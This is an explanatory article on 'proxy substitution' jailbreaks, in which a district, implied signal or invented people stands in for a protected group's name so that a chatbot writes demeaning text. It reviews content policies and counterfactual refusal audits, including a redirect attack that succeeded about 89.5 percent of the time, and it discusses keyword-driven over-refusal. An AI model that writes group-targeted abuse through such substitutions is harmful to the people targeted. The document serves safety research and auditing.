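# Proxy substitution attacks on category-based content restrictions in language models

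## How a substitute for a group's name gets past a refusal

Proxy substitution is a way of getting a language model to demean a group of people without naming the group. Chatbots usually decline to write an insulting passage about a religious or ethnic minority. If the user then replaces the minority's name with, for example, the region where most of its members live or a fictional people, the model sometimes writes the passage. The insult is largely unchanged and often still targets the same people.

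A refusal can depend on a group's name because of how developers build refusals into a model. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it able to continue almost any kind of writing, including abuse. Safety training then teaches it which requests to refuse or to answer with care. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests with the replies they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score the model's replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers can also add a guard classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or disallowed. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, report from earlier work that safety training often fails on novel or disguised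 inputs, and that separate filters are flexible to deploy but not very effective.

A model can learn different rules from the same training examples. Suppose a training set contains several thousand requests for demeaning text, and nearly all of them name one of thirty groups. The model could learn that demeaning people is wrong, or it could learn to refuse when hostile words appear near one of those thirty names. Both rules fit the examples equally well. Labels for a guard classifier have the same ambiguity. If some names appear far more often in disallowed requests than in allowed ones, the name alone becomes evidence against a request.

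Models' behaviour fits this account in both directions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behaviour, found that demographic keywords alone can trigger a refusal even when the prompt has no harmful intent. This is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Khorramrouz and Levy found selective refusal, in which a model refuses a harmful request about one group but answers the same request about another. For example, a model declined to produce stereotypes of Mexicans but supplied stereotypes of the French. They did not trace the cause. Developers disclose little about the data behind their safeguards, so the account about thirty names is an inference from behaviour.

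### Two rules that agree until the name changes

Discrimination laws and content policies often rely on a list of protected characteristics, which are attributes, such as race or religion, for which people may not be attacked. A category-based restriction is a rule, or a learned habit of refusing, that depends on which group a request names. The table compares the simplest such restriction with an alternative that uses no list.

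| Request | List rule: refuse if the request demeans a group on the list | Harm rule: refuse if the answer would demean people for who they are |
|---|---|---|
| An insulting essay about a listed religious group | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same essay about the residents of one district | Answer | Refuse |
| The same essay about an invented people | Answer | Depends on what readers could do with the text |
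| A translation of an old propaganda leaflet against a listed group, for a history class | Refuse, on a strict reading | Answer |
| A question about a listed group's holidays | Answer | Answer |

Both rules give the same result on the first row, which is the one a developer is most likely to check. A counterfactual swap, which changes only the group in a request and compares the responses, can distinguish the rules if some of the groups swapped in are not on the list. Researchers can also distinguish them by leaving a group out of training and then testing whether the learned behaviour extends to it. The holiday question detects a model that has learned something cruder than either rule, which is to react to the group's name and ignore the rest of the sentence.

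Two reviewers can apply the list rule and get the same result, and a user can predict it, but it covers only the people somebody thought to list. A harm-based defence considers what an answer would do to people, whatever label the request uses. It avoids this gap, but deciding whether an answer targets people "for who they are" takes judgement. While mocking a district's parking is banter in most places, mocking its residents' intelligence may be an attack on the minority that lives there, and a model has to know who lives there to recognise it. Khorramrouz and Levy favour judging content and intent over demographic identifiers. Their experiments show that existing refusals are uneven, but they did not build the kind of safeguard they recommend or test whether it would do better.

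### Four substitutions

The simplest substitution replaces the group's name with a correlated real category, such as a nationality, a region or a neighbourhood. The category is a proxy in the ordinary sense, a word or feature that picks out many of the protected group's members without naming the group, though it also picks out people outside it. Such categories vary a good deal in how well they stand in for a group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that country of birth cannot by itself establish ethnic origin. Where a policy lists national origin, substituting a nationality does not get around the rule, because the nationality is itself a listed name.

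An implied signal suggests a group without naming it. The request gives a character a certain surname or dialect, and the reader infers the group. Names can reveal a lot about group membership. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) notes that lenders seldom have a record of a borrower's race, so they often estimate it from surname and address when they check their own decisions for bias. A safeguard that looks for group nouns will miss a request with only an implied signal, and extending it to flag every name or turn of speech that suggests a group would make it refuse ordinary fiction.

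An invented group has no members, so it is not strictly a proxy. The resulting text is a template, because anyone can replace the invented name with a real one. Readers will also recognise a real minority behind the invented group if the stereotypes are familiar enough. But satirists and fantasy writers often treat imaginary peoples rudely, and there is less evidence for applying a harm rule here than in any other case. Invented groups are also useful to researchers because safety training cannot have included them by name.

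In the remaining kind of substitution, a person first gets the model to write about a group covered by loose restrictions, then later has it redirect the text at a group covered by strict ones. The final request may well name the protected group, but the task is now to edit an insult rather than compose one. Khorramrouz and Levy tried this on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. Two annotators reviewed 500 attempts and judged 94 and 85 percent of them successful; they disagreed mostly over cases where the rewritten text was milder than the original. These rates are high, but they come from a single, older model.

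Proxy substitution differs from misspelling a group's name, translating the request into another language, or wrapping it in role-play. Those methods disguise a request that is still about the named group. Reversing the disguise recovers the original request, including the name, so a step that cleans the input before it reaches the model can in principle deal with them. A request about a district is already in plain language and means what it says, so there is nothing to clean. The two kinds of method can be combined, but a test that mixes them will not show which one the model failed on.

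### How strong a proxy is

A hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom belong to a minority, can illustrate the strength of a proxy. One district has 8,000 residents, and 7,200 of them belong to the minority. A user asks for a demeaning claim about "people from the district".

The claim about "the district" applies to 8,000 people, of whom 7,200, or 90 percent, belong to the minority. The higher that share, the more safely a listener can take "the district" to mean the minority. The other 800 residents are insulted along with the targets. The minority has 10,000 members in total, so the claim covers 72 percent of them; the remaining 2,800 live elsewhere.

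Either number is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. Naming an apartment block whose 50 residents are all members gives a hit rate of 100 percent but reaches only half a percent of the minority. "People in this town" reaches every member, but only 10 percent of the people it covers are members. That is the same as the minority's share of the population, so the phrase carries no information about the group.

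Sharma, who works at the lending firm Upstart and wants to find proxies among the inputs to credit models, combines the two numbers in a formula. The odds that a random inhabitant belongs to the minority are 1 to 9, and for a random resident of the district they are 9 to 1. Knowing that someone lives in the district therefore multiplies the odds by 81. Dividing the district's reach among members (72 percent) by its reach among everyone else (800 of 90,000, or 0.89 percent) gives the same factor. Sharma uses this factor, which statisticians call the Bayes factor, to measure a proxy's strength. In a town where half the inhabitants belonged to the group, a district that was 90 percent members would have a factor of only 9, because the starting odds would already be even.

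Whether the district counts as a proxy depends on the measure. If at least 95 percent of the people a word picks out must be members of the group, the district does not qualify. Meeting that threshold requires a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, 171 for this minority, and about 614 for a group at 3 percent, which is Sharma's own example. A fixed percentage is thus hardest to meet for the smallest groups. Sharma proposes fixing the factor and letting the percentage vary. At a factor of 19, the threshold for the town's minority drops to 68 percent, which the district easily exceeds.

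A category that is a weak proxy overall can also contain a single value that is a strong one. In a well-known set of US census records, Weerts and colleagues found only a weak overall association between native country and race, 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet all 23 people from Laos were in the same racial category. With so few people, the perfect match may be partly due to chance.

These figures only reflect where people live. If everyone in town uses the district's name to mean the minority, the 2,800 members who live elsewhere will take an insult to the district as aimed at them too. A strong proxy is also not an attack in itself. Using a framework from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, the extent to which a feature reveals the group, from proxy use, whether the feature drives the outcome. The district has the same capacity in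 a request for its bus timetable as in a request for abuse, so a safeguard that reacted to capacity alone would refuse both.

Scholars disagree about whether a statistical correlation is enough to make a trait a proxy. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, sorts the existing accounts into three families. Statistical accounts look at correlation, sometimes with an added condition. Explanatory accounts look for a history of injustice behind the correlation, and intentional accounts look at why the person chose the trait. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) give a statistical account in which a trait is a proxy when it predicts an outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. This condition also works fairly well for insults. If an insult about a district would fall flat with a listener who didn't know who lived there, the district is a proxy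 for its residents. If the insult would be just as funny to that listener, its target may be something about the district itself, such as the parking. Intention is harder for a model to use because a request seldom includes the user's reason for making it. Hellman also explains why removing proxies one at a time fails in machine learning. When one proxy is forbidden, the system finds another that correlates slightly less well, whereas with a chatbot it is the user who looks for the replacement.

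Lawyers dealt with substitutes for group names long before chatbots, and redlining is the standard precedent. Lenders denied people mortgages because of where they lived, whatever their own finances. The US Federal Housing Administration built the practice into its loan insurance from 1934, as Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* recounts, and Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968. Courts differ on how closely a proxy has to fit. In *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), a US appeals court described proxy discrimination as unequal treatment based on neutral-looking criteria so closely associated with a group that it amounts to open discrimination, such as using grey hair as a proxy for age. It held that also harming people outside the group is no excuse. UK judges, according to Weerts and colleagues, require that everyone the criterion disadvantages belong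 to the group, though it need not affect every member. The imaginary district would therefore fail because of its 800 outsiders, but its reaching only 72 percent of the group would not matter. CJEU (2015) concerned a power company that had mounted electricity meters at least six metres up in a mainly Roma neighbourhood and below two metres elsewhere. The EU's court ruled that the law also covers residents who are not Roma and suffer the same treatment, and that the practice is direct discrimination if the company adopted or kept it for reasons relating to ethnic origin. US credit law has recently moved towards a focus on intention. A federal rule in force since July 2026 removed the "effects test", as the law firm Husch Blackwell reports. According to the wording reproduced by the consumer-law centre NCLC, a neutral criterion now counts as a proxy only if somebody designed or applied it with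 the intention of favouring or disfavouring people by protected characteristic. Two organisations sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

### What "semantically equivalent" can mean

Calling the original request and its substitute "semantically equivalent" can mean at least three things, and not all of them imply that a model that treats the two differently has made a mistake.

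It can mean that both requests are about the same people. That is fairly close to true for the district, at 90 and 72 percent, but nowhere near true for an invented group.

Two texts can be equivalent in the sense that they contain the same insult and differ only in its target. A counterfactual swap guarantees this kind of equivalence, even when the substituted group is invented.

"Equivalent" can also mean that both answers would do the same harm, which is the hardest sense to establish. The same accusation of greed irritates a large and comfortable majority but is much more harmful to a minority that mobs have attacked because of it. Conversely, a passage about an invented people harms no one when the model writes it, but may do the full damage once somebody swaps in a real group's name.

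Khorramrouz and Levy acknowledge that they did not measure how severe the harm was, or how it changed with the target. If consistency means treating the same insult the same way, every gap in their refusal rates can be read as an inconsistency. But if it means treating equal harms the same way, the missing measurement is needed to decide which gaps are faults, because a model that protects a persecuted minority more closely than a secure majority might be doing what a harm rule requires.

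## What written content policies count as a protected group

A model that refuses to insult one group but insults another may have failed, or it may have done what its developer asked. Developers publish part of what they ask for in model specifications, which describe how they want a model to behave, and usage policies, which list what customers may not do with it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications, though little independent guidance exists for writing them. Social media companies have written similar rules for much longer, as instructions for the people who decide which posts to remove.

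### Whom the rules name

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids hateful content targeting protected groups, which it describes as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." The rule has root authority, the highest of five levels, so neither developers nor users can override it. A separate rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals has lower authority, and users can override it by explicitly asking for abuse. A user can therefore permit an insult about someone's baldness but not one about their religion, because religion is on the list of protected traits.

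OpenAI illustrates the boundary with a counterfactual swap between two requests. Both ask for an advertisement for a fun and active roommate in Brooklyn, but one excludes white people and the other excludes parents. The model should write the first advertisement without the exclusion. It should include the exclusion in the second, and OpenAI classes a refusal to do so as a violation of the Spec. Other lists of protected groups differ. US housing law, for example, protects families with children, although a federal appeals court held in 2012 that the law does not cover people choosing a roommate.

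The Spec doesn't define how much "etc." covers. The examples exclude parenthood, height and baldness, but leave the status of nationality, caste and region unclear. OpenAI also tells the model to disregard a user's instruction if it conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-ranking rule, even if it complies with the rule's wording. This gives a model some basis for treating a district's name as the name of the minority living there. The Spec allows a model to translate or paraphrase offensive text that the user supplies, because the user already has it, but not to add new disallowed content. Changing the target of an insult to a protected group would, on a natural reading, add such content. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

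OpenAI's separate usage policies, as the company revised them in October 2025, ban violence, "including hate-based violence", and harassment, without listing any groups.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a longer list. It prohibits discriminatory practices or behaviour on the basis of protected attributes, "including" race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability. The word "including" leaves the list formally open, though any addition would still have to be a protected attribute. One earlier version had "nationality", which can mean the passport a person holds, instead of the current "national origin", which usually means where a person or their ancestors came from. Another earlier version, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, lacked caste and disability but ended with "any other identifying trait". A user's home district might have qualified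 under that phrase, but this is harder to argue under the current text.

Much of the same policy does not depend on a list of protected groups. Anthropic forbids promoting violence or intimidation against any individual or group, coordinating harassment of a group, and spreading conspiratorial narratives meant to target a group. A pamphlet urging violence against the residents of a district breaks these rules whoever the residents are. A page of contemptuous jokes about them breaks the policy only if someone counts the jokes as "hateful behavior", which Anthropic also bans but does not define, or decides that the district stands in for an ethnicity.

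The policy has separate lists for other harms. Anthropic bars customers from using biometric data to infer people's race, political opinions or trade union membership, among other things, and from exploiting people because of their age, disability or economic situation. The policy therefore protects union members from one kind of surveillance but does not include them in its discrimination clause. OpenAI's Spec has a similar mismatch. In one example about political manipulation, OpenAI wants the model to refuse posts designed to stir up young adults in Great Britain, a group the user chose by age and country, although the hate rule mentions neither trait.

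Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans generating "hatred or hate speech" and, in a separate item, harassment and insults, but it does not list protected groups. Google's *Content and Abuse Program Policy*, which governs posts on a forum for AI developers, does include a list in its definition of hate speech, beginning with race or ethnic origin and religion. When Google updated the generative AI policy, it said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the new text added no rules and left enforcement unchanged, so a change in wording is weak evidence of a change in treatment.

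Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which covers posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is the most detailed of the four. The January 2025 version defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people, rather than concepts or institutions, on the basis of a protected characteristic. It lists race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease, and adds partial protections for people outside the list.

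| Hate rule | Nationality | Caste | Migration status | Occupation | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec (October 2025) | Only through "etc." | Only through "etc." | Only through "etc." | Only through "etc." | Only through "etc." |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Listed, as national origin | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Google, generative AI policy | No list | No list | No list | No list | No list |
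| Meta, Hateful Conduct (January 2025) | Listed, as national origin | Listed | Against the most severe attacks | Some protection alongside a listed trait | Only if the word is a common proxy |

The last cell reflects a sentence in Meta's hate rule that the other three lack. Meta says it sometimes treats certain words as proxies for protected groups, depending on local usage. A district's name could therefore count as a proxy in a city where everyone uses it to mean a minority, but not in a city where it has no such meaning.

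None of the four hate rules mentions fictional groups. Anthropic's omission may be significant, because the company explicitly extends other rules to fiction. It prohibits sexualising minors "including in fictional settings", for example, but its discrimination clause has no such phrase. The clause probably doesn't cover a novelist's contempt for an imaginary people or, on the same reading, similar text that somebody intends to use as a template for attacking a real group.

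MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, defines hate as responses that demean or dehumanise people on the basis of their "sensitive, personal characteristics". Meta adopted the same definition for Llama Guard 3, an open guard classifier. Nationality and caste clearly fit this definition, but region and occupation fit only if the person labelling the data considers them sensitive. Llama Guard also takes the definition as part of its input, so a company running it can add "region of residence" without retraining the classifier. However, the classifier learned from examples labelled under the original definition and may not apply the new words reliably.

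### Facebook's rule for combined traits

Facebook's early rules, which thousands of moderators had to apply, show how adding a word to the description of a protected group can remove its protection. In June 2017 Julia Angwin and Hannes Grassegger, writing for the news organisation ProPublica, published slides that Facebook used to train moderators. On one slide, moderators had to choose which of three groups the company protected from hate speech (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

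Facebook's list of protected categories included race, sex, religious affiliation and national origin. A group defined by two listed traits was protected, but a group defined by one listed and one unlisted trait was not. The rule therefore protected white men, who are defined by race and sex, but not black children or female drivers, because age and driving were not on the list.

This result is strange by the measures used for the imaginary town. Every black child is black, so an insult to black children has a hit rate of 100 percent and misses only black adults. That is a closer fit than a district that picks out a minority with 90 percent accuracy. Yet Facebook withheld protection from the phrase even though it contained the group's own name, so someone could get past the rule without using a proxy.

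The rule was meant to allow criticism of groups such as a nation's bankers or a church's bishops. Moderators would have to delete such criticism if every mention of a listed trait brought protection. An unlisted word sometimes gives the real reason for a complaint, as when somebody attacks a country's police for what the police do. But the rule gave moderators no way to distinguish a word that explains the hostility from one that only narrows its target. Angwin and Grassegger describe a US congressman's post calling for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, which stayed up because it targeted a subgroup. Facebook did, however, remove an activist's post that called all white people racist.

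The documents classed migrants as "quasi-protected", which shielded them from calls for violence and dehumanising claims but not from calls for exclusion, because Facebook wanted to leave room for arguments about immigration. Meta still makes a version of that distinction. It has also addressed the gap shown on the slide by protecting age when it appears with another protected characteristic, and by giving occupation some protection on the same condition. These changes cover age and occupation because people noticed those cases. Adding a hobby or a neighbourhood to a group's name still raises the question of whether the group is protected.

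Search engines have relied even more on fixing individual cases. Autocompletion suggests ways to finish a query, based partly on what other people have typed, and some suggestions were derogatory. In December 2016 Google removed one about Jews after the journalist Carole Cadwalladr publicised it in the Observer. *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023) later compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo across many social groups. It found heavy moderation for sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, and much lighter moderation for age and gender, where derogatory stereotypes still appeared. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta lists all include gender or sex, but none includes political groups, so the engines' practice does not closely match what companies usually write down.

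Removing too many search suggestions also does little harm, because people can still type the rest of the question if an engine suppresses every suggestion after a group's name. But a chatbot that refused every question containing the name would withhold the answer.

### A country's people and its government

Nationality is a doubtful case even though Anthropic and Meta both list national origin, because a country's name can refer to its people, its government or something its government has done. "Russia is brutal" might be about a national character, a regime or a war. Companies want to stop hatred of the people but can hardly forbid criticism of the state, so a rule that reacted to hostile words near a country's name would block a good deal of ordinary journalism. Names for peoples are only a little clearer, since newspapers write "the Americans" when they mean the American delegation.

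The word "Zionist" was an especially contested case for Meta. It can refer to supporters of a political movement, but some people use it to mean Jews or Israelis. Until 2024, Meta treated the word as a proxy only in narrow circumstances. In July 2024, after consulting 145 stakeholders from civil society and academia, it widened the rule to remove attacks on "Zionists" that were not explicitly about the political movement and that used antisemitic stereotypes or threatened harm to Jews or Israelis. Its examples included claims that Zionists control the media, comparisons with vermin and calls for physical violence.

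Meta did not add "Zionist" to its list of protected groups. Criticism of the movement stayed within the rules, and whether a use of the word was acceptable depended on the rest of the sentence. A claim that Zionists secretly control the media makes little sense as criticism of a political programme, but it closely matches an old accusation against Jews. That stereotype is the evidence that "Zionist" is being used to mean Jews.

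Meta had not settled how to treat posts that call a whole nationality criminal, and it referred the question to the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its moderation decisions. In September 2024 the Board ruled together on three cases in which Meta had removed the content. A Facebook post called both Russians and Americans criminals, but described the Americans as more honourable because they admit their crimes. A Threads post called all Israelis criminals and mentioned genocide. An Instagram comment accused all Indians of being rapists.

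The Board restored the Facebook post, which it read as referring to the two states and their policies, and upheld the removal of the others. Its reasoning suggests that a moderator can look at the type of crime and at the word "all". States commit war crimes and admit or deny them, whereas rape is a crime of individuals. The word "all" directs an accusation at everyone who holds a nationality. These signs conflict in the Threads post, which explicitly accused every Israeli of genocide, a crime people usually attribute to states. The Board asked Meta to add an exception to its rule for cases where the actors (such as soldiers or officials) or the crimes (such as atrocities) imply a reference to a state.

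The same ambiguity should be easier for a chatbot to handle in one respect. A moderator must either keep or remove a finished post, but a model asked for a harsh essay about a country can usually find an option between refusing and complying in full, such as criticizing the ministers and the policy without attacking the population's character. However, the model has less context than the moderator, who can often see the surrounding thread, the author's other posts and the news event that prompted the post.

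### Why companies keep lists

Platforms use lists despite these failures partly because of scale. Facebook had about 4,500 moderators in 2017 and wanted them to reach the same decision on the same post. Its head of global policy management, Monika Bickert, conceded to ProPublica that the rules did not always produce perfect outcomes, which she attributed to applying one policy to a global community.

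A list also lets outsiders check whether a company follows its policy. Anyone can take the eight attributes in Anthropic's clause, write the same hostile request about groups of each kind, and compare the results with the published commitment. Google's term "hate speech" is much harder to test against, because the company could answer that a particular insult doesn't fit its own understanding of the term. Open-ended wording such as "any other identifying trait" would cover the residents of the district even if nobody had thought of them, but it would also cover fans of a football club.

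A policy that lists race as a protected trait covers white people as much as black people. OpenAI's examples of protected targets include white people and Christians, both majorities in the United States. By that standard, a model that refuses to demean a minority's religion but demeans the majority's has made a mistake. The legal scholar Danielle Citron objected to such symmetry in 2017, telling ProPublica that Facebook's rules would protect those who least needed it and take protection away from those who did. OpenAI's standard gives no reason to object, however, when a model treats a race and a profession differently. A gap in refusal rates between two groups within a listed trait should therefore be interpreted differently from a gap of the same size between a listed group and an unlisted one.

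These policies describe what companies want, and their models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that the public version may leave out details. Such details can matter a great deal. In Facebook's slides, the rule about combined traits mattered more to black children than the list itself did. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how closely models follow their developers' published guidelines. It generated prompts to test each of more than 100 statements from those guidelines, used models to judge the responses of 16 models from six developers, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Because the prompts are based on what the developers wrote, an audit of this kind is likely to test race and religion thoroughly but may never include a prompt about the district.

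## Experiments that change only the group named

For a counterfactual swap, researchers usually write a request with a blank and fill it with one group after another. The method is based on counterfactual fairness, which *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the requirement that a model's output stay the same when two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute. Keeping the rest of the request fixed is useful because chatbots' answers shift with small changes in wording. If one user asks politely about Christians and another asks rudely about Muslims, a difference between the answers could come from the tone, whereas in a swapped pair it can come only from the group or from chance.

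Most studies report only the gap between the two groups' refusal rates, not how often swapping the group changes the model's decision. Suppose a model receives 800 requests about group A and the same 800 about group B. It refuses 640 of them in both versions, 60 only for A and 20 only for B, and answers the remaining 80 in both. Its refusal rates are 87.5 percent for A and 82.5 percent for B, a gap of 5 points, but the swap changes its decision on 80 requests (60 plus 20), or 10 percent. The gap shows which group the model protects more. The share of changed decisions matters more for proxy substitution, because a user who wants an insult needs only one version that the model will answer.

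### Demeaning requests about 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy took short harmful prompts that could apply to anyone from WildGuardMix, a public, mostly machine-written collection of prompts for testing safeguards, and turned them into 800 templates. They filled each template with one group at a time, drawn from 5 genders, 5 sexual orientations, 10 religions and 21 nationalities, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

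The models refused most of these prompts whoever the target was, including about 86 percent in a random sample of 500 responses. Among religions, every model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists, with atheists and Christians also near the bottom. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. For sexual orientation, all the models complied most often when the target was heterosexuals. Of the five genders, Gemini and Llama protected transgender men and women the most. Differences between groups were significant for every combination of model and trait except GPT-4o and gender.

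The rest of the ranking varied more between models. Besides Mexicans, GPT-4o was most protective of Chinese people and Iranians, Llama of Ethiopians and Congolese, and Gemini of Ethiopians, Turks and Indians.

When Khorramrouz and Levy replaced "Jews" with "Jewish people", refusal rates did not change significantly, so the models' pattern of refusals does not depend on one exact word. But the two phrases are very similar and both name the group outright, so the result is little help in predicting how a model would treat a district named in the group's place.

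The researchers also combined traits into 24 groups, such as Mexican men, and tested these with half of the templates. Combining two lightly protected groups gave a refusal rate close to the lower of their separate rates if one group was men, and close to the higher if one was women. Combining a highly protected group with a lightly protected one gave about the same refusal rate as the highly protected group alone. Under Facebook's 2017 rule, by contrast, black children lost the protection that black people had. The experiment combined only traits that content policies usually list. It did not add an occupation or a neighbourhood to a religion, the kind of combination that Facebook's rule failed to protect.

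These refusal rates are more reliable than the study's figures for the other responses. A keyword search identified about 72 percent of the responses as refusals, and each model then labelled the rest of its own responses as refusals, partial refusals or compliance. Compared with human labels, the process scored 98 percent for refusals on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, but only about 55 percent for the other two categories. A partial refusal typically supplies the harmful text with a disclaimer, and even human annotators agreed on fewer than half of these cases. The study can therefore show that a model refused less often for one group than for another, but it is much weaker evidence of how much usable abuse the model wrote.

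### Redirecting an insult to a protected group

Khorramrouz and Levy tried to make Llama redirect insults at groups it had refused to insult. One annotator judged 94 percent of the attempts successful and the other 85 percent, for an average of 89.5 percent. Their agreement looks poor, at only 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

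The 0.31 is low partly because the success rates are high. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 81 percent of the time. The annotators agreed 87 percent of the time, which is 6 of the possible 19 points above chance and gives the 0.31. These figures also imply that both annotators saw a success in about 83 percent of attempts, a safer estimate than the average.

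Khorramrouz and Levy conclude that safeguards cannot be effective unless they work equally well for every group, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. Equal refusals across the 41 groups would remove one source of insults to rewrite, but a user could still write the original insult themselves or ask for one about an invented group. A model that examined the rewritten text would stop the attack even if its other refusals remained unequal. Llama, which failed at the rewriting step, was also the most compliant of the three models, answering in full about twice as often as the others.

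### Jokes about the poor and jokes about the rich

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked for jokes in which a member of one group makes fun of another. They wrote 80 templates, half light-hearted and half hostile in purpose, and filled them with 33 identities. They paired each identity with others of the same type, so a wealthy person joked about a poor person but not about a Muslim. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4. A response counted as a refusal if it did not supply the requested joke, even if it offered a kinder one.

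Their main measure is the Asymmetric Refusal Rate. If RR(A→B) is the share of requests a model refuses when A jokes about B, then

ARR = |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|

The largest difference in refusal rates was 67.5 percentage points, for Claude with the pair wealthy and poor. Claude refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person joked about a poor one than when the roles were reversed. Forty of the requests were light-hearted and 40 were hostile, so each kind must account for at least 14 of the 54.

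The table gives the rate in percentage points for some of the pairs with the largest gaps. In every row, the models refused more often when the target was the group named first.

| More protected / less protected | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor / wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Physically disabled / able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
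| Black / White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Fat / skinny | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Janitor / software engineer | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Jewish / atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

This measure swaps the speaker along with the target, so a gap could come from either. Kim and colleagues also sent each request without a speaker, and they call the difference made by naming one the Speaker Effect. With GPT-4o, naming a skinny speaker lowered refusals of jokes about fat people by 10 points, and naming a fat speaker lowered refusals of jokes about skinny people by 1.25 points. Removing both effects raises the asymmetry from 43.75 to 52.5 points, all of it due to the target. The same calculation gives 34 points for Claude, 34 for DeepSeek and 39 for Gemini. For body weight, at least, refusals depend mainly on who the joke is about.

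The results for wealth, weight and occupation suggest that the models have learned something broader than a list of protected groups. The published hate rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't mention the poor, and only Meta's protect janitors, when occupation is mentioned alongside a listed trait. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 47 percent of requests for a lawyer's joke about a janitor and 20 percent of requests for a janitor's joke about a lawyer. A rule based on listed traits would not produce any of the gaps in the table, because it would protect both groups in a row or neither.

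Kim and colleagues think the models have learned a ranking of social privilege, in which jokes about less privileged groups are worse than jokes about more privileged ones. The models may have learned this from safety training, or from the many arguments about comedy in their pretraining text. Kim and colleagues included xAI's Grok as a model trained with less censorship, and its gaps were mostly small, which suggests that the other models' gaps come from safety training. But Grok's training differs in other ways too, and its 25-point gap for race was larger than Claude's.

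A small gap isn't necessarily a good result, because a model would have an Asymmetric Refusal Rate of zero if it wrote every hostile joke in both directions or refused every harmless joke.

Two checks supported GPT-4o's labels. When Llama 3 relabelled all 61,600 responses, the direction of the gap was the same for 42 of 44 pairs, and the two exceptions had gaps of under 5 points. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 97 percent of 1,540 responses. Some of the difference between directions was in how GPT-4o refused. Its refusals were usually flat when a White speaker joked about a Black target, but it more often offered a substitute joke in the reverse case.

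### What automated judges miss

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* covers many more models: 21, all with downloadable weights. Its main results on demographic groups come from ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 machine-written statements on 13 groups, roughly half of them toxic. The statements about one group are not copies of the statements about another, so this is not a true swap test. The audit adjusts each group's refusal rate to the same mix of toxic and benign statements, which moved the rates for Llama 3 8B by at most 1.16 points, but it cannot adjust for differences in what the statements allege.

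Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 percent of benign prompts about Jews, its highest rate for any group. It also had one of its highest rates of harmful answers to toxic prompts about them, 0.19 percent, compared with 0.04 percent for Muslims. Reacting to a group's name did not reliably prevent harmful answers about that group. But both rates of harmful answers are tiny, amounting to roughly 19 answers about Jews and 4 about Muslims out of nearly 10,000 toxic prompts per group.

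The choice of judge made a larger difference than that. The audit used two language models as judges, and one labeled 0.11 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to toxic prompts as harmful, while the other labeled 1.12 percent. Across all the models, the judges' refusal rates correlated almost perfectly (0.990), but their rates of harmful answers correlated only weakly (0.356). The judges disagreed mostly about responses with disclaimers or indirect help.

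The audit's general conclusion that models protect disabled people less also needs qualifying, because it rests heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that gave harmful answers to 9 percent of toxic prompts about mental disability. Disability did not stand out in most of the other models, and in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, mental disability had the lowest rate of harmful answers of all 13 groups.

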